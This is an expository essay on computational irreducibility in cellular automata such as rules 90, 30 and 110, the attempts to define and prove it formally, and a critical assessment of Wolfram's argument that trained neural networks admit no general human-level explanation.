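# Computational irreducibility and whether neural networks can be explained

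## What does it mean for a computation to have no shortcut?

A process is computationally irreducible if no method gives its state after n steps substantially faster than going through the steps. The physicist Stephen Wolfram set out the idea in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* (1985) and suggested that many natural systems have this property. He and others have since extended the idea to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind language models and image recognition, and they infer that nobody should expect a general, human-level explanation of how such networks work. To judge that inference, a reader needs some familiarity with trained networks and with cellular automata, the very small programs in which irreducibility is easiest to see.

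### Cellular automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white, that changes in steps. At each step, one fixed rule determines every cell's new colour from the current colours of that cell and its left and right neighbours.

Write 1 for black and 0 for white. Three cells in a row can then form eight patterns, from 111 to 000. A rule is a choice of output for each of the eight, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. The usual way to number them, which Cook (2017), in *Sierpinski triangle strikes again*, spells out for rule 90, is to read the eight outputs as a binary number. Two of the rules matter most here:

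| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 (01011010) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 (00011110) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One update of rule 30 can be worked out by hand, for example on a row with three adjacent black cells, 111, on an endless white background. Every cell updates at once, based on the old row. A white cell with two white neighbours stays white, which leaves five cells to work out. From left to right, their neighbourhoods are 001, 011, 111, 110 and 100. The table gives 1, 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the next row is 11001.

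Starting each rule from a single black cell (row 0) and repeating the update seven times gives these patterns:

```
      Rule 90              Rule 30
  .......#.......      .......#.......
  ......#.#......      ......###......
  .....#...#.....      .....##..#.....
  ....#.#.#.#....      ....##.####....
  ...#.......#...      ...##..#...#...
  ..#.#.....#.#..      ..##.####.###..
  .#...#...#...#.      .##..#....#..#.
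  #.#.#.#.#.#.#.#      ##.####..######
```

Under rule 90, the colour of any one cell in row 1,000,000 can be found very quickly. The table shows that a cell turns black exactly when its two neighbours differ. If black is 1 and white is 0, the rule adds the two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd. Each entry in Pascal's triangle is likewise the sum of the two entries above it, so the black cells in row n of the automaton are the odd entries in row n of the triangle, as Wolfram explains in *Pascal's triangle and rule 90*. Entry j, counting from 0, sits 2j − n places from the centre, and the cells between entries are white.

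The nineteenth-century mathematician Édouard Lucas found a way to tell whether an entry in Pascal's triangle is odd without building the triangle. Entry j of row n is odd exactly when n, written in binary, has a 1 in every place where j has a 1. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so entries 0 (000), 1 (001), 4 (100) and 5 (101) of row 5 are odd. Entries 2 (010) and 3 (011) are even because they have a 1 in the middle place, where 5 has a 0. This matches the actual row, which is 1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1.

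One million in binary is 11110100001001000000, which has twenty digits. For the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre, j is (1,000,000 + 48,576) / 2 = 524,288. In binary, that is 2^19, a 1 followed by nineteen zeros. One million also has a 1 in that place, so the cell is black. Two places further right, j is 524,289. Its last binary digit is 1 where one million has a 0, so that cell is white. Each answer takes about twenty digit comparisons. Simulation takes roughly 10^12 cell updates, because there are a million rows and row t is up to 2t + 1 cells wide. Doubling n adds one digit comparison but quadruples the work of simulation.

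The picture alone gives little hint of this shortcut. Rule 90's nested triangles look intricate, and Cook notes that the pattern depends critically on the starting row. A random first row produces something that looks like noise, but the shortcut still works. Because the rule only adds, the patterns that grow from separate starting cells overlay one another without interacting. Any cell in row 1,000,000 therefore depends on only 128 cells of the first row, one for each odd entry in that row of Pascal's triangle. (One million has seven binary 1s, and 2^7 = 128.) Checking whether an odd number of those 128 cells are black replaces the trillion updates. Wolfram also reports a class of systems that have shortcuts even though their behaviour does not look simple, but he suspects that such systems are very rare.

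Nobody knows a comparable method for rule 30, though the rule is hardly more complicated. If p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells, the new cell is black exactly when p + q + r + qr is odd. Without the product qr, this would be rule 150, which only adds, like rule 90, and has its own digit test. In the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, the nth cell is black exactly when n, written in binary, ends in an odd number of zeros. With the product, the formulas for later rows keep growing, and as far as anyone can tell, they do not simplify in a way that saves work.

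*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about rule 30's centre column, the sequence of cells running straight down from the first black cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The questions are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n operations. The first billion cells show no repetition, and 500,025,038 of them are black and 499,974,962 white. Wolfram ran many statistical tests and found no significant deviation from randomness. He also tried to find a neural network that would compute the column with less work, without success. He strongly suspects that rule 30 is irreducible, but he has no proof.

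The threshold in the third question is n operations, although direct simulation takes about n². Wolfram has no doubt that fewer than n² operations could suffice, since only a small share of possible patches of cells ever occur in the pattern. An irreducible process may therefore allow some saving, but not one as large as rule 90's. The difficulty also varies between cells of rule 30. On the left of the pattern the diagonals become periodic, and over roughly the first 100,000 steps the edge of this orderly region moved left by about a quarter of a cell per step. Cells far enough to the left are easy to predict, but nobody has found a quick way to compute the one under the starting point.

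*Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) leaves the prize questions open, but its analysis of the first 131,072 cells of rule 30's centre column puts a limit on one type of shortcut. This shortcut is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads the binary digits of n from last to first and then outputs the colour of cell n. Four states are enough for the column of rule 150 described above, while rule 30's centre column would require at least 8,191. The result excludes only small machines of this design, and another kind of shortcut could still exist.

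### A formula in place of the steps

A *predictive shortcut* is a method that gives a system's result with much less computation than running the system. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* (2002) describes most of the great successes of theoretical science as ways to reduce the computation that a prediction needs. One early success was the formula for a single idealised planet orbiting a star. An astronomer can put a date into the formula and get the planet's position without tracing the path up to that date, so a date a million revolutions ahead takes hardly more work than tomorrow's. Rule 90 has a predictive shortcut, and rule 30 is the standard candidate for a system without one. Where irreducibility holds, Wolfram writes, prediction takes "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself".

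Computational irreducibility is a different obstacle from chaos, in which tiny errors in the starting conditions grow until they spoil a forecast. In rule 30, the starting row is a single black cell and the rule has eight entries, so a forecaster knows both exactly, and the only difficulty is the amount of computation.

The 1985 paper also gives a reason to expect that some systems have no shortcut. Wolfram argues that a predictor can get ahead of a physical system only if it can perform more sophisticated computations than the system can. But the predictor is also a physical system, a kind of computer. If the system under study can act as a general-purpose computer, no predictor is more sophisticated, and the only way to predict the system is to follow it step by step. Wolfram also suggests that irreducibility is common and extends to many systems that are not general-purpose computers.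 That wider claim rests on examples and on failed searches for shortcuts. He recalls spending a huge amount of time looking for a direct procedure for rule 30, and says his lack of progress first led him to consider that irreducibility might exist.

A formula for a computation's outcome counts as a shortcut only if it is easy to evaluate. Wolfram, in *Formulas [and computational irreducibility]*, points out that one can always build some formula for the outcome of a cellular automaton, if only by writing out all the steps as one enormous expression. A shortcut must also work for every n, because for any single n there is always a very fast program that just prints the right answer, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) observe in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. They describe the claim that most systems lack a shortcut as Wolfram's conjecture, and they find his informal definition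 appealing but not robust enough to use in proofs.

### Trained networks

An artificial neural network is also a set of simple operations, though a much larger one. Its basic part, called a unit, takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a number called a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the result, usually after a nonlinear step such as replacing negative values with zero. Units that work in parallel on the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A *forward pass* runs one input through all the layers to produce one output.

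A small network can carry out rule 90's update. Its inputs are L and R, the colours of the left and right neighbours. The first layer has two units. Unit A computes L + R, and unit B computes L + R − 1, replacing any negative value with zero. The output is A − 2B.

| L, R | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The weights in this example are easy to choose by hand, because the task is known in advance and tiny. Practical networks have anywhere from thousands to many billions of weights, and training sets them. Training usually starts from random values. A program runs examples through the network and scores the outputs with a formula, the loss, which is large when they are far from the wanted ones. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased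 slightly. The program moves every weight a small distance in the downhill direction,

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope),

and repeats the whole procedure with further examples, often for a very large number of rounds. This is gradient descent. People choose the layout of the network, the examples and the loss. Nobody picks the individual weights, and the finished network comes with no notes on what any of them is for.

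A language model is a network of this sort that works on text, cut up into tokens (words or pieces of words). One forward pass computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is called *step-by-step generation*. A forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, but the loop can run for as many rounds as the answer needs. The loop somewhat resembles a cellular automaton, since it applies the same weights again and again to text that comes to include the network's own output. Anyone who claims that "the network" has no shortcut has to specify whether they mean a single forward pass or the whole loop.

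Interpretability research tries to find out how a trained network produces its outputs from what happens inside it. Suppose, for example, that a researcher receives the weights of the small network above without being told its purpose. She tries all four inputs and sees that unit B is above zero only when both neighbours are black. "Both neighbours are black" is then a *feature*, a property of the input that the network represents in its internal activity. She also sees that A counts the black neighbours and that the output subtracts B twice, which cancels the count when it reaches two. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together do an identifiable job, and here the whole network is one circuit. Her explanation is that the network outputs 1 when exactly one neighbour is black.

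She can also test her account of the parts by holding B at zero. If B only cancels the case of two black neighbours, this should change the output from 0 to 2 for that input and leave it unchanged for the other three, which is what happens. Interventions like this are the usual way to measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network does. They matter because an explanation can sound right, and even predict the outputs correctly, but still be wrong about how the network computes them.

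Her one-sentence account is an *explanatory shortcut*, a description much simpler than the full list of weights and operations that still explains why the system behaves as it does. This differs from a predictive shortcut. Rule 30 has a complete description only eight entries long, but as far as anyone knows, finding the colour of the millionth cell in its centre column still requires running it. A large network is nearly the reverse. A computer can run a forward pass in a moment, but the network's description contains billions of numbers, too many for a person to take in. Anyone who has the weights can list, in order, every multiplication and addition that led to a given output. What would they need beyond that list to understand the network rather than merely run it?

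## What has been proved about irreducibility, and what is conjecture?

Nobody has proved that any particular system is computationally irreducible in the full sense Wolfram had in mind. Researchers have proved that some problems have no fast solution, and that rule 110, another elementary cellular automaton, can act as a general-purpose computer. Neither result is the same as irreducibility, and part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility exactly.

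The definitions and theorems below refer to the number of steps a Turing machine takes. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, has an endless tape divided into cells, each holding a symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. A finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and when the machine halts. Some versions have several tapes, each with its own head.

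### Speed and path

Zwirn and Delahaye start each automaton from one black cell. They compare simulation, which produces all the rows up to row n in order, with producing row n by any method. The table shows roughly how the number of steps grows with n.

| Rules | Simulation | Row n directly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 8, 12, 32, 36, 40, 44, 76, 96 | n | constant |
| 2, 6, 16, 24 | n | n |
| 18, 26, 90, 158 | n² | n |
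| 30, 110 | n² | unknown |

(Their fourth class lists rule 90 where this table has rule 30. This is a misprint, because rule 90 is already in their third class and their text on the fourth class discusses rule 30.) Rule 90 takes about n steps here because row n can have 2n + 1 cells, which any method has to write out, although computing a single cell takes only a few digit comparisons. Rule 158 is an easier case. Its even-numbered rows repeat 1110 and end in 1 (row 4 is 111011101), so a program can write them without looking at any earlier row.

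Only the last class could contain irreducible automata, but a test that only compared speeds would also admit automata from the second class. For example, Rule 2 moves a single black cell one place to the left at each step. Simulating n steps and writing row n directly both take about n steps, so no method is faster than simulation, even though the cell moves in a straight line and is easy to predict.

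Wolfram recounts that until the 1990s, people assumed the nth digit of π could be found only by computing all the earlier ones. In 1995 Simon Plouffe found a method that skips them, but it still takes at least on the order of n operations. In *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, Zwirn (2013) therefore separates the intuition that no method is faster than going through the steps from the intuition that no method avoids the intermediate states. He treats the second as more demanding and includes both in his definition of irreducibility.

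Taken literally, though, the condition "no method avoids the intermediate states" is too strict. A program could swap black and white, run the colour-swapped version of rule 30, and flip every cell back at the end. It would never pass through rule 30's own rows before the last one, but it would do all the same work. Zwirn and Delahaye describe the general case, in which one program computes, step by step, results that differ slightly from the automaton's states, and a second program corrects the final result. This should not count as a shortcut, so the definition has to allow for paths that are nearly the same.

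### Three definitions that fail and one that works

Kolmogorov complexity, an established measure of complexity, is poorly suited to defining irreducibility. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Zwirn and Delahaye consider calling an automaton irreducible if the complexity of row n always exceeds that of the number n by some margin. But by their account, a rule that only adds a black cell to each end of a black bar meets this condition, and its rows are trivial to predict. Kolmogorov complexity also measures a program's length rather than its running time. "Run rule 30 from one black cell for a million steps" completely describes the millionth row, and the same sentence with a different number describes any other row, however long the run takes.

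Charles Bennett's logical depth is roughly the time that the shortest program for a string takes to print it. Zwirn and Delahaye first try requiring each row to be deeper than the one before, but depth may drop in an occasional row even if it rises on average. They then require depth on the order of n². This requirement fails for processes that give only a yes or a no at each step, such as the colour of one cell in rule 30's centre column, because a single 0 or 1 can be neither complex nor deep. Depth is also defined separately for each row, with a different shortest program for each, whereas a shortcut is one program that works for every n.

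The final definition compares other machines with the fastest one that writes out all the rows in order. Let T(n) be the total time this fastest machine takes to write the rows up to row n, so that T(n)/n is its average time per row. Another machine counts as an *approximation* of this simulation if it writes a stand-in for every row, in order, and one fixed program can convert each stand-in into the true row in far less time than T(n)/n. An automaton is irreducible if every machine that computes row n for every n is such an approximation.

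Whether two programs count as the same path depends on how many operations the conversion may take. For rule 30, computing the average row takes about n operations, and so does flipping the colours of a whole row. Under the original wording, the colour-swapped program would therefore count as a different path, which the definition was meant to prevent. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, uses a looser version in which the conversion may take up to a fixed multiple of the operations in the average step.

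Zwirn and Delahaye prove from the definition that an irreducible automaton has no shortcut. By definition, any machine that computes the automaton's rows writes stand-ins for them along the way. Adding the conversion program at each stage gives a machine that writes out every true row and takes hardly any extra time. This new machine is a simulation, so it cannot be faster than the fastest simulation, and neither can the original machine.

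The theorem gives the consequences of irreducibility but does not prove that anything is irreducible. At the end of their paper, Zwirn and Delahaye list a proof for an explicit case as an open problem. Their candidates include rule 30, rule 110, the nth prime number, n factorial and the powers of two in base 10. The powers of two are a doubtful choice. In 2013 Zwirn discussed the similar case of powers of three, where a program can skip many of the smaller powers because 3^(2n) is 3^n × 3^n. It can reach 3^1000 with 14 multiplications, and the same method works for 2^1000. In 2023 Zwirn wrote that a proof for rule 110 was still missing and that the existence of even one irreducible function was an open mathematical problem.

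The definition also assumes that a fastest machine exists. Manuel Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some artificial problems have no fastest machine, because for every program that solves them there is another that is much faster. Zwirn excludes such problems because it is widely believed that no natural problem behaves this way.

### Limits on speeding up a computation

A cellular automaton can always be simulated without carrying out every step individually. By the linear speed-up theorem, for any machine with running time f(n) and any fraction ε, however small, another machine does the same job in εf(n) + n steps. It does this by handling several steps at once. For rule 30, a table with 2^21 entries, about two million, can give the colour of a cell ten steps later from the 21 cells around it, so a program with this table can jump ten rows at a time. The interesting shortcuts are those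 whose saving grows with n.

The number of steps also depends on the type of machine. Zwirn and Delahaye estimate that simulating an elementary automaton takes on the order of n³ steps on their one-tape machine, because the head keeps moving back and forth, but only n² with two tapes. At best, extra tapes reduce a running time to about its square root.

Larger savings are sometimes impossible, because the *time hierarchy theorem* proves that machines with somewhat more time can solve problems that they cannot solve with less. For example, a two-tape machine can solve some problems in about n²(log n)² steps that no such machine can solve in n². The standard proof constructs such a problem using a machine that takes the description of another machine, runs the other machine on that description for a limited time, and gives the opposite answer. Any faster program proposed for this problem gives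 the wrong answer when the input is its own description.

A similar limit holds for a universal Turing machine, which can run any other machine from a description of it. Running a program this way takes longer by a factor of only about log n. If the universal machine could be sped up substantially on all its inputs, every program would run faster through it, including programs for problems that the hierarchy theorem proves cannot be solved quickly. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no speed-up greater than a factor of about (log n)² is possible.

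This result makes rigorous the core of Wolfram's 1985 argument that nothing can predict what a general-purpose computer will do faster than the computer itself runs. But it applies to the machine's whole range of inputs, so some individual inputs may still be predictable. For example, a universal machine can run rule 90, whose later states can be calculated much faster than by simulating every step.

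### Why one finite computation is never irreducible

All of these statements concern infinitely many cases. For any single case, however large, the fastest program just prints the answer. Somebody may have to run rule 30 to learn the colour of the millionth cell in its centre column, but in the theory only the steps of the finished program count, and that program is either "print black" or "print white". Irreducibility is a property of a process as some number grows without limit, so anyone who calls a system irreducible has to say which number.

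Wolfram's prize questions fix the starting row and let the number of steps grow. In complexity theory, the input usually grows instead, and a problem's difficulty is judged by the hardest inputs of each size. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, point out that the usual complexity classes don't apply to a machine with one fixed input, while Wolfram's question still makes sense there. The difference matters for rule 110, because the strongest theorems about it concern the hardest inputs of each size rather than a fixed starting row.

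### Rule 110

Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if its right neighbour is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. Matthew Cook proved that this rule is universal, and his later paper *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (2009) builds on that proof to give explicit instructions for translating any Turing machine into a starting row. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) describes the two main parts of the proof, which show that a very simple device called a cyclic tag system can be universal and that rule 110 can imitate such devices.

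A cyclic tag system works on a string of Ys and Ns and cycles through a fixed list of strings, one per step. At each step it deletes the first letter of the string and, if that letter was Y, adds the current list item to the end. With the list YN, N and the starting string YY, the next strings are YYN, YNN and NNYN. In rule 110, small patterns called gliders travel across a regular background, and their collisions carry out the deletions and additions. The central part of the starting row encodes the string, a repeating pattern on the right encodes the list, and there is another repeating pattern on the left. The 14-cell sequence 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the original Turing machine halts.

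Cook's proof does not cover what rule 110 does from a single black cell, the start that Zwirn and Delahaye use. Even for the special starting rows it does cover, it left open the possibility of an enormous shortcut. The original construction could turn t steps of a Turing machine into exponentially many steps of rule 110, and a shortcut might have existed that only removed the extra steps. In 2006 Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a construction that needs only polynomially many steps, meaning at most some fixed power of t. The running times in *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007) imply about t² log t steps. A test like the one for rule 90, whose running time grows only with the number of digits in n, therefore cannot work for all these starting rows. If it did, computers could finish almost any long calculation in a tiny fraction of the time, which would contradict the hierarchy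 theorem.

Neary and Woods then proved that predicting rule 110 is *P-complete*. The prediction problem is to find the colour of a given cell after a given number of steps from a given starting row. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The P-complete problems are the hardest in P, because every other problem in P can be rewritten as a case of them with little computation. If many processors working in parallel could predict rule 110 in a time that grew only as a power of log n, they could do the same for every problem in P. Most computer scientists think this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

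Smaller shortcuts are still possible. Someone who knows that a row of rule 110 encodes a Turing machine can run that machine directly, in t steps instead of t² log t, and learn whether it halts. For any power k, *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs an automaton that takes n^k steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine. Predicting this automaton is still P-complete, but with k = 3, running the Turing machine for a hundred steps gives the result of a million steps of the automaton.

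Universality and P-completeness make a very large shortcut for all starting rows impossible or unlikely, but they do not rule out moderate savings for all starting rows or large savings for particular ones. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore claims more than the theorems support when it infers from rule 110's universality that computing a cell in row N means "simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts".

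### Rule 30

Nobody has even shown that rule 30 is universal. Wolfram Science's *The Wolfram 2,3 Turing Machine Research Prize*, an undated page, lists the question among the field's striking unsolved problems. Wolfram's three prize questions about rule 30 were also still open in September 2026, when *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* left them unanswered.

The most progress has been on the first question, whether the centre column ever becomes periodic. Erica Jen showed in 1986 that no two columns of the pattern can both become periodic. Her argument runs rule 30 sideways. The colours of a cell, its right neighbour and the cell directly below it determine the colour of its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. If both columns repeated, the whole region to their left would repeat too, but it does not, because the first row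 contains only one black cell. Since the argument needs information from a second column, it does not show whether the centre column alone becomes periodic.

Another paper from that month, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026), proves that no column can stay a single colour for ever if the starting row has at least one black cell but only finitely many. Since every later row also has finitely many black cells, the centre column can never settle into all white or all black. The paper does not rule out longer repeating patterns. In rule 90, which also runs sideways, the centre column does stay white for ever if the starting row has just two black cells, one on each side of the centre at the same distance. A proof for rule 30 therefore has to use a property that rule 90 lacks.

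The diagonals on the right-hand side of rule 30's pattern are periodic, but even the lengths of their periods have no known formula. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) proves that nested patterns appear in automata of this type, yet it finds no obvious regularity that would give the length of the nth diagonal's period in less than exponential time. The known values come from computing the 121 rightmost diagonals down to row 2^40, about a trillion rows.

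The status of such problems may change quickly. In November 2026, the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reported that people had used AI to solve hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September.

### Is there no shortcut, or has nobody found one?

Zenil and colleagues suggest that Wolfram's principle may mean that we know of no shortcut for most complicated systems. They think Wolfram does not say whether he means this or the stronger claim that no shortcut exists.

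Researchers tested how well an automatic search could find shortcuts. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols on 21 inputs each, and stopped any run that had not halted after 1,000 steps. A program then looked for formulas that fit the results and used them to predict the missing values, and the researchers checked these predictions by running the machines for longer. In the final round, the program found formulas for all but eight of the 1,684 incomplete sequences. Those eight came from the machines with the longest runs, one of which took 894,481,409 steps to halt.

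Machines this small mostly do simple things, so the low failure rate is weak evidence about larger systems. The failures are not evidence of irreducibility, since the program could recognize only certain types of formula. In several cases, it failed to detect a pattern just because the output had been converted from binary to decimal.

Their reading fits rule 30 well, because the only evidence that rule 30 has no shortcut is that searches for one have failed. It doesn't account for every missing shortcut, since the hierarchy theorem proves that some problems have no fast method.

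### Chaos, undecidability, randomness and incompressibility

People often run irreducibility together with four other properties, and each of them can occur without it.

A chaotic system can have an exact shortcut. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, and each step doubles it and drops the whole-number part. In binary, this deletes the first digit after the point, so the state after n steps is the starting number without its first n digits. An error in the starting number doubles at every step until the forecast is useless, but anyone who has the exact digits can find the state at step n without computing the earlier steps.

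Undecidability concerns questions that no algorithm can answer in every case, usually questions about what happens eventually. No algorithm can tell, for every starting row of Cook's type, whether the 14-cell sequence will ever appear. Running the rule for n steps always gives the row after n steps, so finding that row is never undecidable. A shortcut through the steps need not reveal the eventual outcome. A 2026 article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин*, describes work by Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge on 11 six-state Turing machines. An AI system found rules that cover many steps of these machines at once and proved them in Lean 4, a program that checks proofs, but nobody knows whether any of the 11 ever halts.

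Randomness is also compatible with a shortcut. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) states that if coin tosses decide the colours of rule 30's first row, every cell in every later row is black with probability exactly one half. Its proof relies on a lemma that is false as stated, but the result is correct. In rule 30, changing the left neighbour always changes the new cell, so each block of cells can come from exactly four blocks in the row above. If all blocks of a given length are equally likely in one row, they are therefore equally likely in the next. The same holds for rule 90, which has a shortcut. The theorem does not apply when the first row has a single black cell, and whether rule 30's centre column is random from that start is still open.

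Incompressibility concerns the length of a description, not the time it takes to run. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten digits. But a program that contains the record can print it as fast as any other million symbols. The millionth row of rule 30, started from one black cell, can be described in a sentence, but there is no known quick way to produce it. Rule 30 started from a million coin tosses has a long description and also no known quick way to run it, while rule 90 started from one black cell has a short description and can be computed quickly.

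## How does the argument run from cellular automata to neural networks?

The claim that rule 30 has no shortcut rests on failed searches for one, while the claim that trained neural networks are similar rests largely on pictures. Wolfram makes this second claim most fully in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, an essay from August 2024. He built and trained learning systems simple enough to draw in full, and in most cases could not identify a mechanism in the result. He concludes that we should not expect a human-level explanation of how trained networks work in general.

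### Learning systems simple enough to draw

The essay starts with an ordinary network of about 100 weights, which learns a one-variable function that jumps between 0 and 1. Every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. Wolfram then reduced this to a mesh, where each unit takes input from at most two others, and the mesh learned the same function with about the same number of weights. A mesh can be drawn row under row, like the history of a cellular automaton, with every intermediate value visible, but he still found it hard to understand what was going on inside.

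He then removed the continuous weights by using a *rule array*, a grid that works like an elementary cellular automaton except that each position has its own rule. In the first example, every position uses either rule 4 or rule 146.

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

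Under rule 4, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are white, and white cells never turn black. Under rule 146, a black cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly one neighbour is black. The choice of rule at each position corresponds to the weights in a neural network.

The goal was an array in which the pattern from a single black cell survives for exactly 50 steps and then dies out. To train the array, a program switched the rule at one random position, ran the array again, and kept the change unless it made the result worse. Many changes had no effect on the pattern's lifetime, but occasionally one made it jump. The procedure reached 50 steps, and repeated runs produced different arrays that did so. A few of these arrays were simple, but in Wolfram's view most just "happen to work".

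And/Xor arrays have even simpler parts. Each cell reads only two cells and combines them with either And (black if both are black) or Xor (black if exactly one is black). These arrays can compute any function of 0-or-1 inputs that gives 0 when all the inputs are 0, and Wolfram found arrays for the functions he tried by making random changes one at a time.

He also trained a rule array on the numerical function from the start of the essay. The input is the position of one black cell in the top row, and the output is the position of a black cell in the bottom row. The program kept a change if the total error over the training examples did not increase. After 50,000 changes, the array came close to the right answers. Other runs almost always produced accurate arrays too, each one different, and again he saw no identifiable mechanism.

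The closest he came to a language model was a much reduced transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It learned to continue a sine wave but failed on a more complicated curve.

### The argument in four statements

Wolfram does not number the steps of his argument, but they amount to this:

1. Simple programs are commonly computationally irreducible.
2. Training keeps whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone can understand it.
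3. So trained systems typically contain irreducible processes.
4. So there is no general narrative explanation of how they work.

Statement 1 is the conjecture discussed in the previous section. Wolfram bases it on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the thesis that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as any other system's. Statement 2 is true of his experiments and, at least roughly, of gradient descent, since the loss usually measures only how good the outputs are.

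Statement 3 is meant to follow because a search that accepts any program that works will usually find an irreducible one if the space is full of them. Wolfram writes that even on very simple problems, training ends up using "what we can expect to be computationally irreducible processes", but he does not prove that any trained array is irreducible. Statement 4 is that people can trace every step of such a process and see that it works, but have no higher-level account of why.

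The essay uses "general narrative explanation" to mean both a general science of machine learning and an account of how a particular network works. The variety between runs is evidence against a single mechanism shared by all trained arrays, but not against each array having its own, since ten engineers can build ten different clocks and each can be explained.

Wolfram also uses irreducibility to explain why training succeeds at all. A search that rejects every harmful change could easily get stuck, but he thinks this seldom happens because irreducible behaviour is so varied, and so close to random, that some small change nearly always lets the search continue. The same variety makes the effects of small changes hard to predict. When he slightly altered the starting row of the array that had learned the numerical function, some of the altered rows led to the same final row as before, and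 he found no simple description of which ones did.

He concludes from this that there is a trade-off between a system's power and its understandability. People can know in advance what a system will do only if they make it computationally reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation. He doubts that machine learning could have achieved its successes if people had required the results to be understandable.

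He compares training to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, instead of making bricks that are known to fit. If someone asks why the wall has a certain pattern, the only answer is that those were the stones available. But this explains only where the pattern came from, not how the wall stands up. An engineer can explain that by working out which stones carry the weight of which others, so a mechanism can be intelligible even if it came about by accident.

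Wolfram qualifies his conclusion by saying that every irreducible system contains *pockets of reducibility*, aspects that can be predicted or described simply even though the whole cannot. For example, he regards the motions of gas molecules as irreducible, yet the gas as a whole flows according to simple laws. In large networks, he points to the smooth curves that appear when people plot training progress. He leaves open whether such regularities reveal anything about how a network processes information.

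How much statement 4 rules out depends on these pockets. If they include most of what people want to know about a network, the argument excludes only a complete account. Wolfram moves toward this view in his May 2025 essay *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* When many inputs pass through a network, the patterns of activity in a layer typically form clusters, which he calls "emergent concepts" and treats as pockets of reducibility. He thinks today's networks can easily contain millions of them, most with no word in any human language, and he is unsure whether they are useful concepts or only incidental compression. They closely resemble the features that interpretability researchers look for, and experiments are needed to find out how much those features explain.

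### Do complicated pictures show irreducibility?

The evidence for statement 3 is mostly that the trained arrays look complicated. This is weak evidence, because Rule 90 produces what looks like noise from a random first row and still has a shortcut.

Wolfram's July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* gives better examples, because they involve programs that carry out a task. He searched all the Turing machines with three states and two symbols and found 8,934 that correctly add 1 to any number. Some do it in ways that at first seem almost absurdly complex, but when he drew their histories in compressed form, they turned out to be nested patterns.

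Another example is a three-colour cellular automaton that turns a block of n cells into a block of 2n. It settles after about 9n steps, though the exact number fluctuates in a way that looks random, and the pattern it produces along the way looks complicated. Wolfram can nevertheless explain why it always succeeds. The complicated region has a white rind that either stays where it is or moves inwards. Inside the rind are only two colours, which follow elementary rule 122. The rind could stop for good only if one of these colours disappeared, which never happens under rule 122. The rind therefore keeps moving inwards until only the finished block is left.

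This is an explanatory shortcut, although it gives no formula for the exact settling time. Someone who had seen only the picture might well have put this automaton among the systems that just happen to work.

Some of the arrays in the 2024 essay are also too small for irreducibility to be the obstacle. The rule 30 update, as a function of three cells, has only eight possible inputs. Wolfram shows the smallest And/Xor arrays that compute it and finds no obvious structure that would let a reader see immediately how they work. Being hard to read at a glance is a much weaker property than having no shortcut. Even the hardest three-input functions seem to need only 15 cells, so a reader could work out every cell for every input in at most 120 small steps and then look for the reason the array works.

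### Simple solutions that the search missed

For the 50-step problem, Wolfram notes that a person can build a simple solution with a single, well-placed instance of the second rule. The table above shows how this can work. With rule 4 at every position, a lone black cell stays black forever. If rule 146 replaces rule 4 at that cell's position for the fiftieth update, the cell turns white because both its neighbours are white. The neighbours still use rule 4, so they stay white too, and the pattern disappears.

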